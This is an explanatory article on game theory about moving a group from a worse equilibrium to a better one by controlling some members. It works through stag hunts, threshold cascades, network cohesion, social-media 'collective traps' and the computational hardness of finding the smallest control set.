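# Moving a group from a worse equilibrium to a better one by influencing some of its members

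## Why a group can stay in a state its members would rather leave

A group of people or organisations can settle into a pattern of behaviour that most members would gladly give up if enough others did too. For example, firms keep a clumsy technical standard because their suppliers and customers use it. Polevoy and Schweichhart (2023), in *Attaining Equilibria Using Control Sets*, give the example of a society that has stabilised at high levels of corruption and violence, and ask how to move it to a stable state that people would prefer. The planner is whoever tries to do this, such as a government, manager, campaigner or platform. A planner can seldom direct, pay or persuade everybody. Influencing some members may be enough, because each member's change in behaviour affects what is best for the others.

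The vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices. A player is anyone whose choice counts in the situation, whether a person, a household, a firm or a computer program. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. In symbols, a set of choices s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative s′ᵢ open to that player,

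uᵢ(s) ≥ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the player's payoff and s₋ᵢ stands for the choices of everyone else. Nothing in the definition requires the state to be a good one. Some games have several equilibria, and one can be worse than another for every player. The old state is the equilibrium the group is in, and the new state is the one the planner wants.

### The stag hunt

The standard small example comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In the two-hunter version in *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001), a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, a share of the stag is worth 4, and hunting stag alone yields nothing.

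| Your choice | The other hunts stag | The other hunts hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare loses 1. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag while the other does not loses 3. Both states are therefore equilibria, and two hare hunters can go on earning 3 each for years while knowing that they could earn 4 each by both hunting stag. Their interests do not conflict, but neither has a good enough reason to expect the other to switch.

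### Ten offices and a record system

In a larger example, ten offices each choose between an old record system and a new one. The old system is worth 0 to an office. The new system is worth the number of *other* offices that have adopted it, minus a requirement k that differs from office to office. An indifferent office adopts the new system.

| Requirement k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
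| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff from adopting alone | −1 | −2 | −3 | −5 | −5 | −6 | −6 | −7 | −8 | −9 |
| Payoff when all ten adopt | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When every office uses the old system, any office that adopts the new one alone loses at least 1, so all-old is an equilibrium. All-new is also an equilibrium, because each office then has nine fellow adopters and no requirement exceeds nine. The ten offices together earn 10 × 9 − 52 = 38 under the new system and 0 under the old. The gain is uneven, and the office with requirement 9 earns 0 either way, so it has no reason of its own to want the change.

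Each further adopter raises by 1 what every other office gains from adopting. Economists call this strategic complementarity: the more others choose an action, the more each player gains from choosing it. Games with this property are supermodular. Como, Durand and Fagnani (2021), in *Optimal targeting in super-modular games*, state the condition for yes-or-no choices: the difference uᵢ(1, x₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(0, x₋ᵢ) between switching and not switching never falls when more of the others switch. Such games always have a least and a greatest equilibrium. Here these are all-old and all-new. There are no others, because with one to nine adopters, either some adopter has too few fellow adopters to stay or some office outside has enough to join.

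The requirement k is also the office's threshold, the number or share of others who must have switched before a given player wants to switch. The economist Thomas Schelling developed this idea in the 1970s with a "critical mass" model. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists his everyday examples, including seminar attendance, pick-up volleyball, jaywalking, applause and bank runs. His main finding was that the same group can have several equilibria. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), defined the threshold as the point where a person's benefits from joining begin to exceed the drawbacks, and used the spread of thresholds in a group to calculate how many people would end up joining.

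His best-known illustration compares two crowds of a hundred people. In the first, the thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 acts unprompted, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on through the whole crowd. The second crowd is identical except that the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. This leaves a gap at 1, so only one person acts, even though the average threshold is almost the same in both crowds. Real people are less exact than this, and Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such gaps, and so easier to predict. In the ten offices, the gap is at the very bottom, and nobody starts because no office has a requirement of 0.

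The usual way to work out what happens if some members do start is best-response dynamics, a process in which players take turns switching to whatever is best given what the others now do. Suppose the five offices with the lowest requirements (1, 2, 3, 5 and 5) try the new system for a month and may then choose freely. Each has four fellow adopters. The two offices with requirement 5 are losing 1, so they go back. The remaining three now have two companions each, which is too few for the office with requirement 3. Once it leaves, the last two leave in turn for the same reason, and nobody uses the new system even though half the group tried it.

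If the seven offices with the lowest requirements had tried the new system, each would have had six companions, just enough for the two offices with requirement 6. The office with requirement 7 would then have seen seven adopters and joined, followed by the offices with requirements 8 and 9. If only the six lowest had tried it, the outcome for all ten would have depended on which of the two offices with requirement 6 acted first. The one that had adopted would have had five companions and gone back, while the other would have seen six adopters and joined. A planner who can keep some offices from going back has more options. A control set is a group of players whose switch makes the rest follow.

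### Why the safer state can win

Players who understand the payoffs can still have a reasonable argument for not choosing the better equilibrium. In Skyrms's stag hunt, a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter is more than 75 percent likely to hunt it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the action with the higher expected payoff at even odds risk dominant. Hare is risk dominant here even though hunting stag together pays more. The ten offices have a similar problem. An office that gives each of the nine others an even chance of adopting expects 4.5 fellow adopters. That is enough only for the offices with requirements 1, 2 and 3, and those three alone cannot sustain the new system.

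Chance also tends to keep a group in the worse equilibrium. In a large population whose members pair off at random to play the stag hunt, people usually choose whatever has worked best but occasionally make a mistake or try something new. If everyone starts out hunting hare, these deviations must move three quarters of the population to stag before stag becomes the better choice, whereas a move back to hare takes only a little over one quarter. Skyrms reports from the mathematical literature that when such deviations are rare, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare.

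People in laboratories do better than that, though not reliably. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, pooled the data from eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects. Eight of the sessions used a game that is the same as Skyrms's once the payoffs are rescaled. By the eighth round, about 56 percent of the subjects in those sessions hunted stag, but the groups had settled in opposite equilibria despite their equivalent payoffs, with nobody hunting stag in at least one session and everybody hunting it in at least one other.

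Dal Bó and colleagues then ran an experiment in which subjects played sixteen different stag hunts at once, for fifteen rounds, with a new partner each round. In the last round, the share choosing stag ranged from 9 percent in the least favourable game to 97 percent in the most favourable. Stag was risk dominant in eight of the sixteen games, and a majority chose it in seven of those eight and in none of the others. But results varied between sessions of the same game. In one game where stag was risk dominant, the share choosing stag rose above 90 percent in one session and fell below 20 percent in another. And when other subjects played a single game instead of sixteen, many came to choose stag even where hare was risk dominant. Risk aversion does not explain the pattern, since a payment scheme that removes its effect left behaviour about the same. The safer equilibrium therefore has an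 advantage, whose size depends on how much confidence in others the better one requires, but the payoffs alone do not determine where a group ends up.

### Traps, dilemmas and plain preference

A group may stay in the old state for quite different reasons, and a planner who mistakes one for another will waste their effort. The best-known alternative to the stag hunt is the prisoner's dilemma. In Skyrms's version, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 2 each, which could also be true in a stag hunt. But when one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

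A small change turns the ten offices into a dilemma of this kind. Let each adopter's records be worth 1 to every other office, *whether or not that office has adopted*, and let adopting cost k. As before, each office earns 9 − k if all ten adopt, for a total of 38, and 0 if none does. But each office can now save k by going back to the old system, and it will still benefit from the others' records. Suppose a planner pays all ten to adopt for a year. In the original example, the payments can stop after the year because all-new is an equilibrium. In the altered one, the offices go back when the payments stop, because there is no second equilibrium. The planner would have to keep paying or change the rules permanently.

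Repeated play can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In Skyrms's example, the same two people play repeatedly, with a 60 percent chance of another round each time. A player who cooperates until the other defects earns 7.5 against a partner with the same policy, while a constant defector would earn 7 against that partner. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, but a player does better by cooperating only if they think the other is at least two-thirds likely to cooperate as well.

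The remaining possibility is that the members like the old state. If every office had a requirement of 10 or more, none would adopt even with nine companions, and none would want the others to adopt.

Players behave the same way in the old state in all these cases. The cases can be told apart by asking players whether they would prefer that everyone switched, and whether they would switch themselves if everyone else already had. Players in a stag hunt answer yes to both. Players in a prisoner's dilemma answer yes to the first and no to the second. Players who prefer the old state answer no to the first.

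### Students who would pay for everyone to leave

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked American college students something close to these two questions about TikTok and Instagram, with money at stake. The old state is being on the platform, and the new state is being off it. The main analysis covers 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025.

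The researchers first asked student users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. A series of offers narrowed each answer to a $20 range, and a computer drew the actual offer at random, so students gained nothing by overstating their price. The researchers then repeated the question, telling students to suppose that all other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate for pay. Finally, students chose between leaving things as they were and deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own. Those who chose deactivation then said how much money they would give up to get it.

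| Average per user, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment needed to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed when the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount the student would *pay* for all to leave | $24 | $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to give up TikTok alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to give it up together. Bursztyn and colleagues would read the $79 difference between those valuations as the cost of being the one who is left out. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, mentioned by 40 percent for TikTok and 76 percent for Instagram. UNSW's *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (2026) describes a model of how a group gets into this position. The process is a threshold cascade towards the worse state, in which "instigators" join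 early for visibility and status, and "resistors" who dislike the platform join later, when the disadvantages of staying away have become too great.

Users disagreed more than the averages suggest. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users placed a negative value on their platform's existence, and the median Instagram user valued Instagram's existence at plus $10. A plain survey question reversed the order of the two platforms, with 33 percent of TikTok users and 57 percent of Instagram users saying they would prefer a world without theirs. Both methods find that a large share of users are in a trap, but their results differ enough that the exact share is not very reliable.

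There are other reasons for caution. The mass deactivation never took place, because it required recruiting two-thirds of the students at a university and the researchers did not manage that anywhere. Participants in the Instagram study had put the chance of reaching that share at 45 percent on average. Only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the valuations, and the Instagram users who refused were less hostile to the platform than those who agreed. However, the same procedure gave a clearly positive value for the existence of navigation apps, so the wording of the questions did not by itself produce the negative figures. In a later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) expect similar effects outside colleges, though probably of a different size.

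In an earlier draft, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) called such traps coordination failures, which would make them stag hunts. By June 2024 they were describing "a situation similar to a Prisoner's Dilemma", and the middle row of the table shows why. Leaving does become easier when others leave, as complementarity requires, and the payment users wanted for leaving TikTok falls from $55 to $39. But about 70 percent of users on each platform still wanted payment to leave, even when asked to suppose that the researchers had asked their fellow participants to leave too. For those users, getting everyone off the platform once might not keep them off it.

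However, the test covered only participating students at a single university, some of whom would have stayed on, while the rest of the world kept posting. In the office example, an office with requirement 7 also declines to join when there are five adopters, but it would join if there were nine. Nobody has yet measured what these students would want if nearly everyone they know had left.

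## Control sets: how many players must switch before the rest follow

The size of the smallest control set depends on whether the other players must all want to switch as soon as the first group moves, or can follow one after another, each drawn in by those who switched before. For the ten offices, the smallest control set has five members in the first case and two in the second.

### All at once, or one after another

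Polevoy and Schweichhart define the stricter kind. Let s be the old state and d the new one. A group A is a direct control set if, when its members play their parts in d and everyone else still plays s, every player outside A does best by switching to d as well:

uᵢ(dᵢ, d_A, s_rest) ≥ uᵢ(x, d_A, s_rest) for every player i outside A and every action x open to i.

Each outsider must therefore be willing to switch when only A has switched. In the office example, a group of size a passes this test only if it includes every office whose requirement is above a. Four offices are too few, because seven have requirements above 4. Five are enough, but only if they are the five with requirements above 5, which are 6, 6, 7, 8 and 9. If a planner makes these five adopt, each of the other five sees five adopters and needs no more than that.

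Any n − 1 of the n players form a direct control set between two equilibria because, by the definition of a Nash equilibrium, the last player wants to join once the others have switched. Some groups need that many. For example, if all ten offices had a requirement of 9, the planner would have to control nine of them.

For Como and colleagues, a group S is a sufficient control set if an improvement path leads from S to the new state. The path starts with S on the new action and everyone else on the old one, and it ends with everyone on the new action. At each step, one player outside S changes action without lowering their own payoff.

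Suppose the planner makes the offices with requirements 8 and 9 adopt and keeps them from going back. The offices with requirements 1 and 2 then join, which makes four adopters and brings in the office with requirement 3. Five adopters are just enough for the two offices with requirement 5, and seven are enough for the offices with requirements 6, 6 and 7. Controlling only one office would bring in at most the offices with requirements 1, 2 and 3, and the process would stop at four adopters because the next office needs five.

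Controlling the two most willing offices does not work either. The offices with requirements 1 and 2 provide only two adopters, and the next office needs three, so nobody else joins. These two would have adopted anyway once others had, so a planner gains very little by spending effort on them. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 are sufficient control sets. These are all the pairs drawn from the seven offices with requirements of 5 or more, except the pair in which both offices have requirement 5.

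Once all ten offices have adopted, the planner can stop controlling the two offices, because each now has nine other adopters, enough to meet its requirement. Until then they make losses. When they are the only two adopters, the office with requirement 9 loses 8 and the office with requirement 8 loses 7, and someone must either force them to bear those losses or compensate them.

For this reason controlled players differ from Stackelberg leaders, who move first and choose whatever serves them best, given how the others will react. Controlled players do what the planner asks, as Polevoy and Schweichhart stress. The office with requirement 9 gains nothing from the change, so it would have no reason to go first as a leader. The definition also doesn't require the new state to be better for anybody. In the two-person stag hunt, one hunter who goes after hare is a direct control set for moving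 the pair from stag to hare.

### Counting the missing adopters

For groups like the ten offices, in which everyone responds to the total number of adopters, a short calculation gives the size of the smallest sufficient control set. Let N(m) be the number of offices with a requirement of at most m, and suppose the planner controls c of the n offices. While there are m adopters or fewer, only those N(m) offices can join on their own, so if c + N(m) is no more than m, adoption can never exceed m. To prevent this, c must be at least m + 1 − N(m) for every m from 0 to n − 1. The smallest sufficient c is therefore the largest value of m + 1 − N(m) over that range.

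| m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offices with requirement at most m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| m + 1 minus that number | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty is at m = 4, because no office has a requirement of exactly 4. Only three offices will join before there are five adopters, so the planner has to supply the other two. Controlling the most reluctant offices always achieves the minimum, because the planner never controls an office that would have joined by itself at an earlier stage.

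The same count applies to Granovetter's second crowd, in which one person acts unprompted and nobody has a threshold of 1. The largest value is 1, at m = 1, so a planner can set off the whole crowd by controlling any one person other than the one who would have acted anyway.

Como and colleagues give a version in shares, which suits large groups. Let z be a share of the other players, and let F(z) be the share of players whose threshold is at most z. Their formula for the size of the smallest sufficient control set is

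M = ⌈ n · sup [z − F(z)]₊ ⌉, with z running from 0 to 1.

"Sup" stands for the largest gap between z and F(z), including a gap that the values approach but never reach. The plus sign turns negative gaps into zero, and the outer brackets round up to a whole number. On a graph, F is a rising staircase and z is the diagonal. Where the staircase lies above the diagonal, enough players are willing to switch that the movement continues without the planner's help. Controlling M of the most reluctant players raises the staircase by M/n, so the share of players the planner must control equals the staircase's greatest depth below the diagonal.

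The rounding makes this formula unreliable for small groups. In the ten offices, thresholds are shares of the nine other offices, and the largest gap lies just below z = 5/9, where F is 3/10. Ten times that gap is about 2.56, which rounds up to 3, although two offices are enough. For three players who each need one of the other two, the formula gives 2 when the answer is 1. This happens because the formula includes shares just under 5/9, which no whole number of adopters among nine offices can produce. The error never exceeds one player, so it matters little in a town of ten thousand, but for a committee it is better to use the exact count.

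### When a larger group works less well

Under strategic complementarity, recruiting extra players can do no harm. Como and colleagues prove that if S is a sufficient control set, so is every larger group that contains S. They take the order in which players joined when the planner controlled only S and repeat it with the larger group, skipping anyone the planner already controls. At each step, the next player sees at least as many adopters as before and, by complementarity, is at least as willing to join.

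The argument also explains why the order of moves matters less here than when offices could go back after trying the new system for a month. If the controlled offices are kept on the new system, an office that is willing to switch now will still be willing after others have joined. If players revise their choices one at a time in random order, and everyone strictly prefers the new action when all the others have taken it, a sufficient control set brings the group to the new state with probability one. *Controlling a Social Network of Individuals with Coevolving Actions and Opinions* (2025) extends the result on larger groups to people whose opinions change along with their behaviour, again for supermodular games. In that model, a planner can control some people's actions and other people's opinions, and a combination that works still works when both groups are enlarged.

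Without complementarity, controlling one more player can make the plan fail. Polevoy and Schweichhart show this with a congestion game, illustrated here with eight drivers and four roads. Two drivers start on each of roads A, B, C and D, and the delay on a road equals the number of cars on it. The planner wants everyone to move one road along, from A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. The arrangements before and after this move are both equilibria. If the planner moves the four drivers who started on A and C, those roads are empty and B and D carry four cars each. A driver who started on B would then face a delay of 1 by moving to C and could do no better elsewhere. The same is true of a driver who started on D and moves to A. The four controlled drivers are therefore a direct control set.

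Now suppose the planner also moves one of the two drivers who started on B. Road C has one car, so the other driver from B would face a delay of 2 there but only 1 on road A. That driver goes to A, so the group of five is not a direct control set, even though the group of four was.

The example also shows a weakness in the group of four. If one driver from B goes to C before the other decides, the second driver again prefers A. Polevoy and Schweichhart therefore define a stricter version, the order-independent direct control set, which requires that every remaining outsider still wants to switch no matter which other outsiders have already switched. They set this version aside because even checking whether a given group satisfies it is computationally intractable in general. The weaker version is reasonable where people commit before they can react to one another, as in votes and legal agreements.

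The ten offices do not have this problem. Each early switch makes the remaining offices more willing to switch, so any direct control set is both order-independent and a sufficient control set.

### What any group of a given size can do

A planner who cannot choose which players will answer an appeal needs to know how many are enough, whoever they are. *Viable Nash Equilibria* (Kalai, 2020) measures this with two numbers. The formation index of an equilibrium is the smallest number such that, if *any* group of that many players commits to its part in the equilibrium, each remaining player does best by following, whatever the other uncommitted players do. The defection index is the smallest number of defectors who can give some player a reason to leave the equilibrium. The two indices add up to the number of players.

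Among the ten offices, one defector is enough to destabilize the new state, because the office with requirement 9 then has only eight companions and wants to leave. The defection index is 1, so the formation index is 9. The formation index depends only on the highest requirement, while the size of the smallest sufficient control set depends on all the requirements.

Kalai's example is a game between three Democrats and five Republicans. Each player chooses E or F and earns a point for every member of the other party who has chosen differently. Suppose the Democrats are all on E and the Republicans all on F, and a planner wants the reverse. If two Democrats move to F, the Republicans do better by moving to E one by one, and the third Democrat then follows. If the remaining players must all want to switch at once, the planner needs all three Democrats. Kalai's formation index is 6, because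 a group of five might consist of one Democrat and four Republicans, which would not give the fifth Republican a firm reason to choose E.

| Who must switch first | Ten offices | Party game |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A well-chosen group, with the rest following one after another | 2 | 2 |
| A well-chosen group, with the rest following at once | 5 | 3 |
| Any group of this size | 9 | 6 |

The three numbers are the same when all players are alike and everyone responds to everyone. *Beyond Dominance and Nash* (Kalai and Kalai, 2023) describes such a case, in which 100,000 citizens can rebel or acquiesce. Acquiescing is worth 0. The government jails one randomly chosen rebel for a day, which makes rebelling worth −1 to that person and 2 to every other rebel. A lone rebel will certainly be jailed, but two rebels can each expect to gain 0.5, so one committed rebel makes rebelling the better choice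 for everyone else. If the government instead jails up to a hundred rebels for a year each, and rebelling is worth −365 to each prisoner, rebelling is not worthwhile until there are 18,350 rebels.

Kalai and Kalai call these figures, 2 and 18,350, the critical mass of the rebellion. It is the smallest m such that, whenever at least m players follow the equilibrium, each of them does best by continuing to follow it, whatever the rest do. It equals the formation index plus one, because it counts the deciding player as well as those already committed. They use it to rank equilibria. A critical mass of 1 means that each player's action is best whatever anyone else does, and a critical mass of n means that the state may be an equilibrium only while nobody deviates. The new state in the ten offices has a critical mass of 10, which puts it at the weak end of this ranking, although two well-chosen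 offices can bring it about.

Kim, Min and Wooders (2024) ran an experiment to test whether people are less likely to play an equilibrium with a higher formation index. *Viable Nash Equilibria*, their paper, shares its title with Kalai's. The 150 subjects took part online. In the main version, groups of 20 decided simultaneously whether to participate. Those who participated earned €8 if the number of participants exceeded a threshold and nothing otherwise, while those who stayed out had a 50 percent chance of €8. The threshold is the formation index of the equilibrium in which everyone participates. Each subject faced four thresholds and saw no results in between.

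| Group size and chance of €8 for staying out | Lowest threshold | Second | Third | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 players, 50% (thresholds 4, 8, 12, 16) | 95% | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 10 players, 50% (thresholds 2, 4, 6, 8) | 97% | 93% | 70% | 37% |
| 20 players, 75% (thresholds 4, 8, 12, 16) | 98% | 82% | 50% | 29% |

Participation fell as the threshold rose, as the index predicts. But the index ignores group size. At a threshold of 8, 90 percent of subjects participated in groups of 20, but only 37 percent did in groups of 10. The threshold as a share of the group predicted behaviour much better. The index also ignores what people get by staying out. When the chance of getting €8 by staying out rose from 50 to 75 percent, participation at a threshold of 12 fell from 72 to 50 percent. Overall participation may be inflated, since the screen had "participate" selected in advance.

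Nobody in this experiment was under a planner's control. If eight people had visibly committed to participating when the threshold was 8, participating would have guaranteed the €8 in a group of either size. The results therefore don't show whether the index gives the right number of committed players. They are evidence against using it to predict what people will do when nobody has committed, because each player must then guess how many others will join, and both the size of the group and the value of staying out affect the decision.

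### Who responds to whom

So far everyone has responded to the whole group, but in a network players respond only to their neighbours. A planner therefore has to deal with clusters whose members respond mostly to one another. *Contagion* (Morris, 2000) introduced the concept of cohesion to describe these clusters. A set of players is α-cohesive if at least a share α of each member's neighbours are also in the set.

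Suppose every player switches when at least a share θ of their neighbours has switched. If a set is more than (1 − θ)-cohesive, each member has less than a share θ of their neighbours outside it, so no member will be the first to switch, even if everyone outside has switched. Como and colleagues show that a group is a sufficient control set if and only if it includes at least one member of every such set.

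Suppose a company has one director, ten team leaders and nine staff under each leader. People deal only with their direct superior and subordinates, and they switch when at least half of those contacts have switched. Nine of a team leader's ten contacts are inside the team, as is each staff member's only contact. So even if everyone else in the company switches, a team won't follow unless the planner controls somebody in it. The planner therefore needs at least ten people, one in each team. The ten team leaders are enough, since their staff and the director then follow.

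Cohesion can also help the planner. In the coordination game in *Awareness in collective decision-making* (2026), a set of players can keep to the new action whatever outsiders do if each member has a large enough share of their contacts inside the set. The necessary share is 1/(2 + α), where α now stands for the advantage of the new action over the old. It is a half when there is no advantage and a third when α is 1. In a network with several such sets, different sets can keep to different actions indefinitely, and a planner who wins over one set may be unable to spread the new action beyond it.

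Como and colleagues compare networks of different shapes in which every player switches when at least half of their neighbours have.

| Network | Smallest sufficient control set | With 100 players |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete: everyone is a neighbour of everyone | n/2, rounded down | 50 |
| Line | 1 | 1 |
| Square grid | about √n | about 10 |
| Tree: no closed loops | depends on shape; the neighbours of the end points are always enough | from 1 upwards |

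In a complete network, every player is connected to every other, so the planner has to control half the group before anyone follows. On a line, controlling one player is enough, because each neighbour of a player who has switched then has at least half of their own neighbours on the new action and switches too. On a grid, controlling the players along a diagonal is enough, because each player beside the diagonal has two neighbours on it. Como and colleagues expect well-connected random networks to resemble the complete network, and their simulations support this.

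Morris reached a related conclusion about when behaviour can spread from a finite group to an entire infinite population. It spreads most easily when players' surroundings are sufficiently uniform and the number of players within k steps of a given player does not grow exponentially with k. Lines and grids have this slow growth.

The figure for the line depends heavily on how players treat ties. A player with one neighbour on each action is indifferent, and in the table, indifferent players count as willing to switch. If players need even slightly more than half of their neighbours to switch first, two adjacent players on a line will each wait for the other, and the planner has to control one of every such pair. For a line of 100 players, the smallest control set rises from 1 to 50, the same as for the complete network. A small payoff loss from switching could have this effect, so a planner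 should not rely on a chain of people who are only just willing to switch.

Networks in which some players want to differ from their neighbours are harder still. *On Signed Network Games with Binary Actions* (2025) examines networks that combine this desire to differ with the desire to match. Such games may have no equilibrium, and when one exists, whether the players reach it can depend on where they start and who moves first. The paper uses cohesiveness to find conditions under which a group of players who want to match one another can bring the whole network to an equilibrium in which at least the members of that group agree.

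## Finding the smallest control set

A planner who knows everyone's payoffs can quickly check whether a given group is a sufficient control set by running the chain of switches to see whether it reaches everyone. Como and colleagues calculate that this takes at most (n − s)(n − s + 1)/2 checks of a single player's best choice when s of the n players are controlled. With two of the ten offices controlled, that is at most 36 checks. Under strategic complementarity, the order in which willing players switch does not affect the result.

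Finding the *smallest* group that works can be much harder. If everyone responds to the total number of adopters, the planner only has to count how many more are needed. In a network, the answer depends on who is connected to whom, and the planner may have to compare many groups. A computer can check all of the roughly one million groups that twenty players can form, but a hundred players can form about 10³⁰, which is too many to check.

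### Why nobody has a fast method

Computer scientists call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, such as n² or n³. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check fast. Deciding whether there is a sufficient control set of at most ten players is in NP, because such a set serves as the proof. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for it would provide a fast method for every other problem in NP. No one has proved whether P equals NP, but most computer scientists expect that it does not.

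Como and colleagues prove that the control set problem is NP-complete even in the majority game, where each player switches once at least half of their neighbours have. Their proof turns any instance of 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a majority game. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause is satisfied if at least one of its three conditions holds. For example, making A true, B false and C true satisfies both "A or B or C" and "not A or not B or C".

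The network contains the following players:

- Each variable has two players, one standing for "true" and one for "false", who are neighbours.
- Each clause has one player with four neighbours: a hub player shared by all clauses, and the three variable players that would satisfy the clause.
- Followers have only one neighbour each. A variable player has one follower for every clause it appears in, and the hub has one more follower than there are clauses.

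The planner may control one player per variable, plus one more. The example above becomes a game with 18 players, and the planner may control four of them.

Suppose some choice of values for the variables satisfies every clause. The planner controls the hub and, for each variable, the player that stands for the chosen value. Every clause player now has at least two of its four neighbours on the new action, so it switches. Each remaining variable player then switches too, because its partner and all its clause players have switched, and they make up just over half of its neighbours. The followers switch last.

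Now suppose instead that some group of the permitted size works. The two players for a variable and their followers form a cluster in which every member has more than half of their neighbours inside. The hub and its followers form another. No such cluster will switch unless the planner controls somebody in it, so the planner must control exactly one player in each. If that player is a follower, controlling the follower's neighbour instead works just as well. An uncontrolled variable player can't switch until all its clause players have, so each clause player needs a controlled variable player among its neighbours, besides the hub, before it will switch. The controlled variable players therefore give a choice of values that satisfies every clause.

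A fast algorithm for finding the smallest control set would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly. But the proof concerns the worst case and uses networks built to be difficult, so it does not show that the problem is as hard on the networks planners usually face.

### Settling for a group that is nearly the smallest

Even finding a direct control set close to the smallest size is hard. Polevoy and Schweichhart prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest, for any ε above zero. When ε is small, that factor is close to n, which a planner can achieve without any calculation because any n − 1 players form a direct control set between two equilibria.

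However, the proof uses an unusual game in which a player's willingness to switch depends on whether the players who have not yet switched form a tree, meaning a connected network without closed loops. One more switch can break the tree and make a willing player unwilling. The game therefore lacks strategic complementarity, so the theorem doesn't rule out good approximations for groups like the ten offices.

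Polevoy and Schweichhart also prove that checking whether a direct control set is order-independent is co-NP-complete. Co-NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proof of any "no" answer. Here, one combination of early switchers that deters someone else from switching is enough to prove that the set is not order-independent. Confirming that it is order-independent means ruling out every such combination, and 30 people outside the set can form more than a billion. No fast method exists for this either unless P = NP.

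For networks with complementarity, the closest results come from computer science, where the same problem is called target set selection. Each player has a known threshold, and the task is to find the smallest set of initial adopters that eventually leads the whole network to adopt. *Some Results on the Target Set Selection Problem* (2011) proves that the smallest sets are the same whether players update one at a time or all together.

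Ning Chen showed in 2009 that this problem is also hard to approximate. According to *Whom to befriend to influence people* (2016), Chen's result makes it unlikely that any fast method can guarantee an approximation factor better than roughly 2 to the power log^(1−ε) n. That factor grows more slowly than any power of n but faster than any power of log n, so it is too large to be much use. *Discovering Small Target Sets in Social Networks* (2016) suggests that Chen's result made the problem look hopeless, which would explain why so few researchers had tried practical methods for general networks.

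The smallest control set is easy to approximate when every player switches only after *all* their neighbours have. The planner then has to control at least one end of every link, as on the line of 100 players who each need more than half of their neighbours. *Parameterized Inapproximability of Target Set Selection and Generalizations* (2014) notes that this is the vertex cover problem. If the planner repeatedly picks a link with neither end under control and takes both ends, until no such link remains, the resulting set is at most twice the minimum size.

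### Networks and games with a shortcut

The smallest control set is easy to find in a tree because a planner can work inwards from the tips. In the company with ten teams, the planner skips the ordinary staff, who will follow their leaders, and then takes control of each leader, because none of the staff will move first. A single pass therefore finds the smallest control set, the ten team leaders.

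The same idea extends to networks that are nearly trees. Ben-Zwi and colleagues found a method whose running time is n to a power that grows with the treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. *The Parameterized Complexity of Problems on Outer k-Planar Graphs* (2026) improves on this for networks that can be drawn with all players on a circle and no link crossing more than k others. There, the power of n stays fixed as k grows, and only the factor multiplying it increases. *Minimum Contagious Sets in Trees with Degree-Proportional Thresholds* (2026) also notes that a set works for the whole network exactly when it works in each connected part, so one can solve each part separately.

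Polevoy and Schweichhart use the structure of the payoffs, as well as the network, to simplify the search. Several of their results concern congestion games, in which players choose resources and the cost of a resource depends on how many use it. If all players have the same options and costs *fall* as more people share a resource, everyone makes the same choice in any equilibrium. If two players chose differently, the one with the higher cost would do better by copying the other. The players are then interchangeable, so the planner only has to try one group of each size, starting from 1.

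In a singleton congestion game, each player uses exactly one resource, like the eight drivers who each choose one of four roads. With n players and m resources, the smallest direct control set never has more than n − n/m members, rounded down, because the planner can always succeed by controlling everyone except the players meant to end up on the most popular resource. For the eight drivers this gives a limit of six, although four are enough.

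Polevoy and Schweichhart's method quickly finds the exact minimum, but it requires two assumptions. At most one resource may attract movers at any time, and the cost comparison between two resources must not reverse when each has one fewer user than in the new state. The method tries each resource as the attractive one, works out who would not go where the planner wants, and keeps the smallest group it finds. The eight-driver example violates the first assumption because roads A and C become equally attractive once both are empty.

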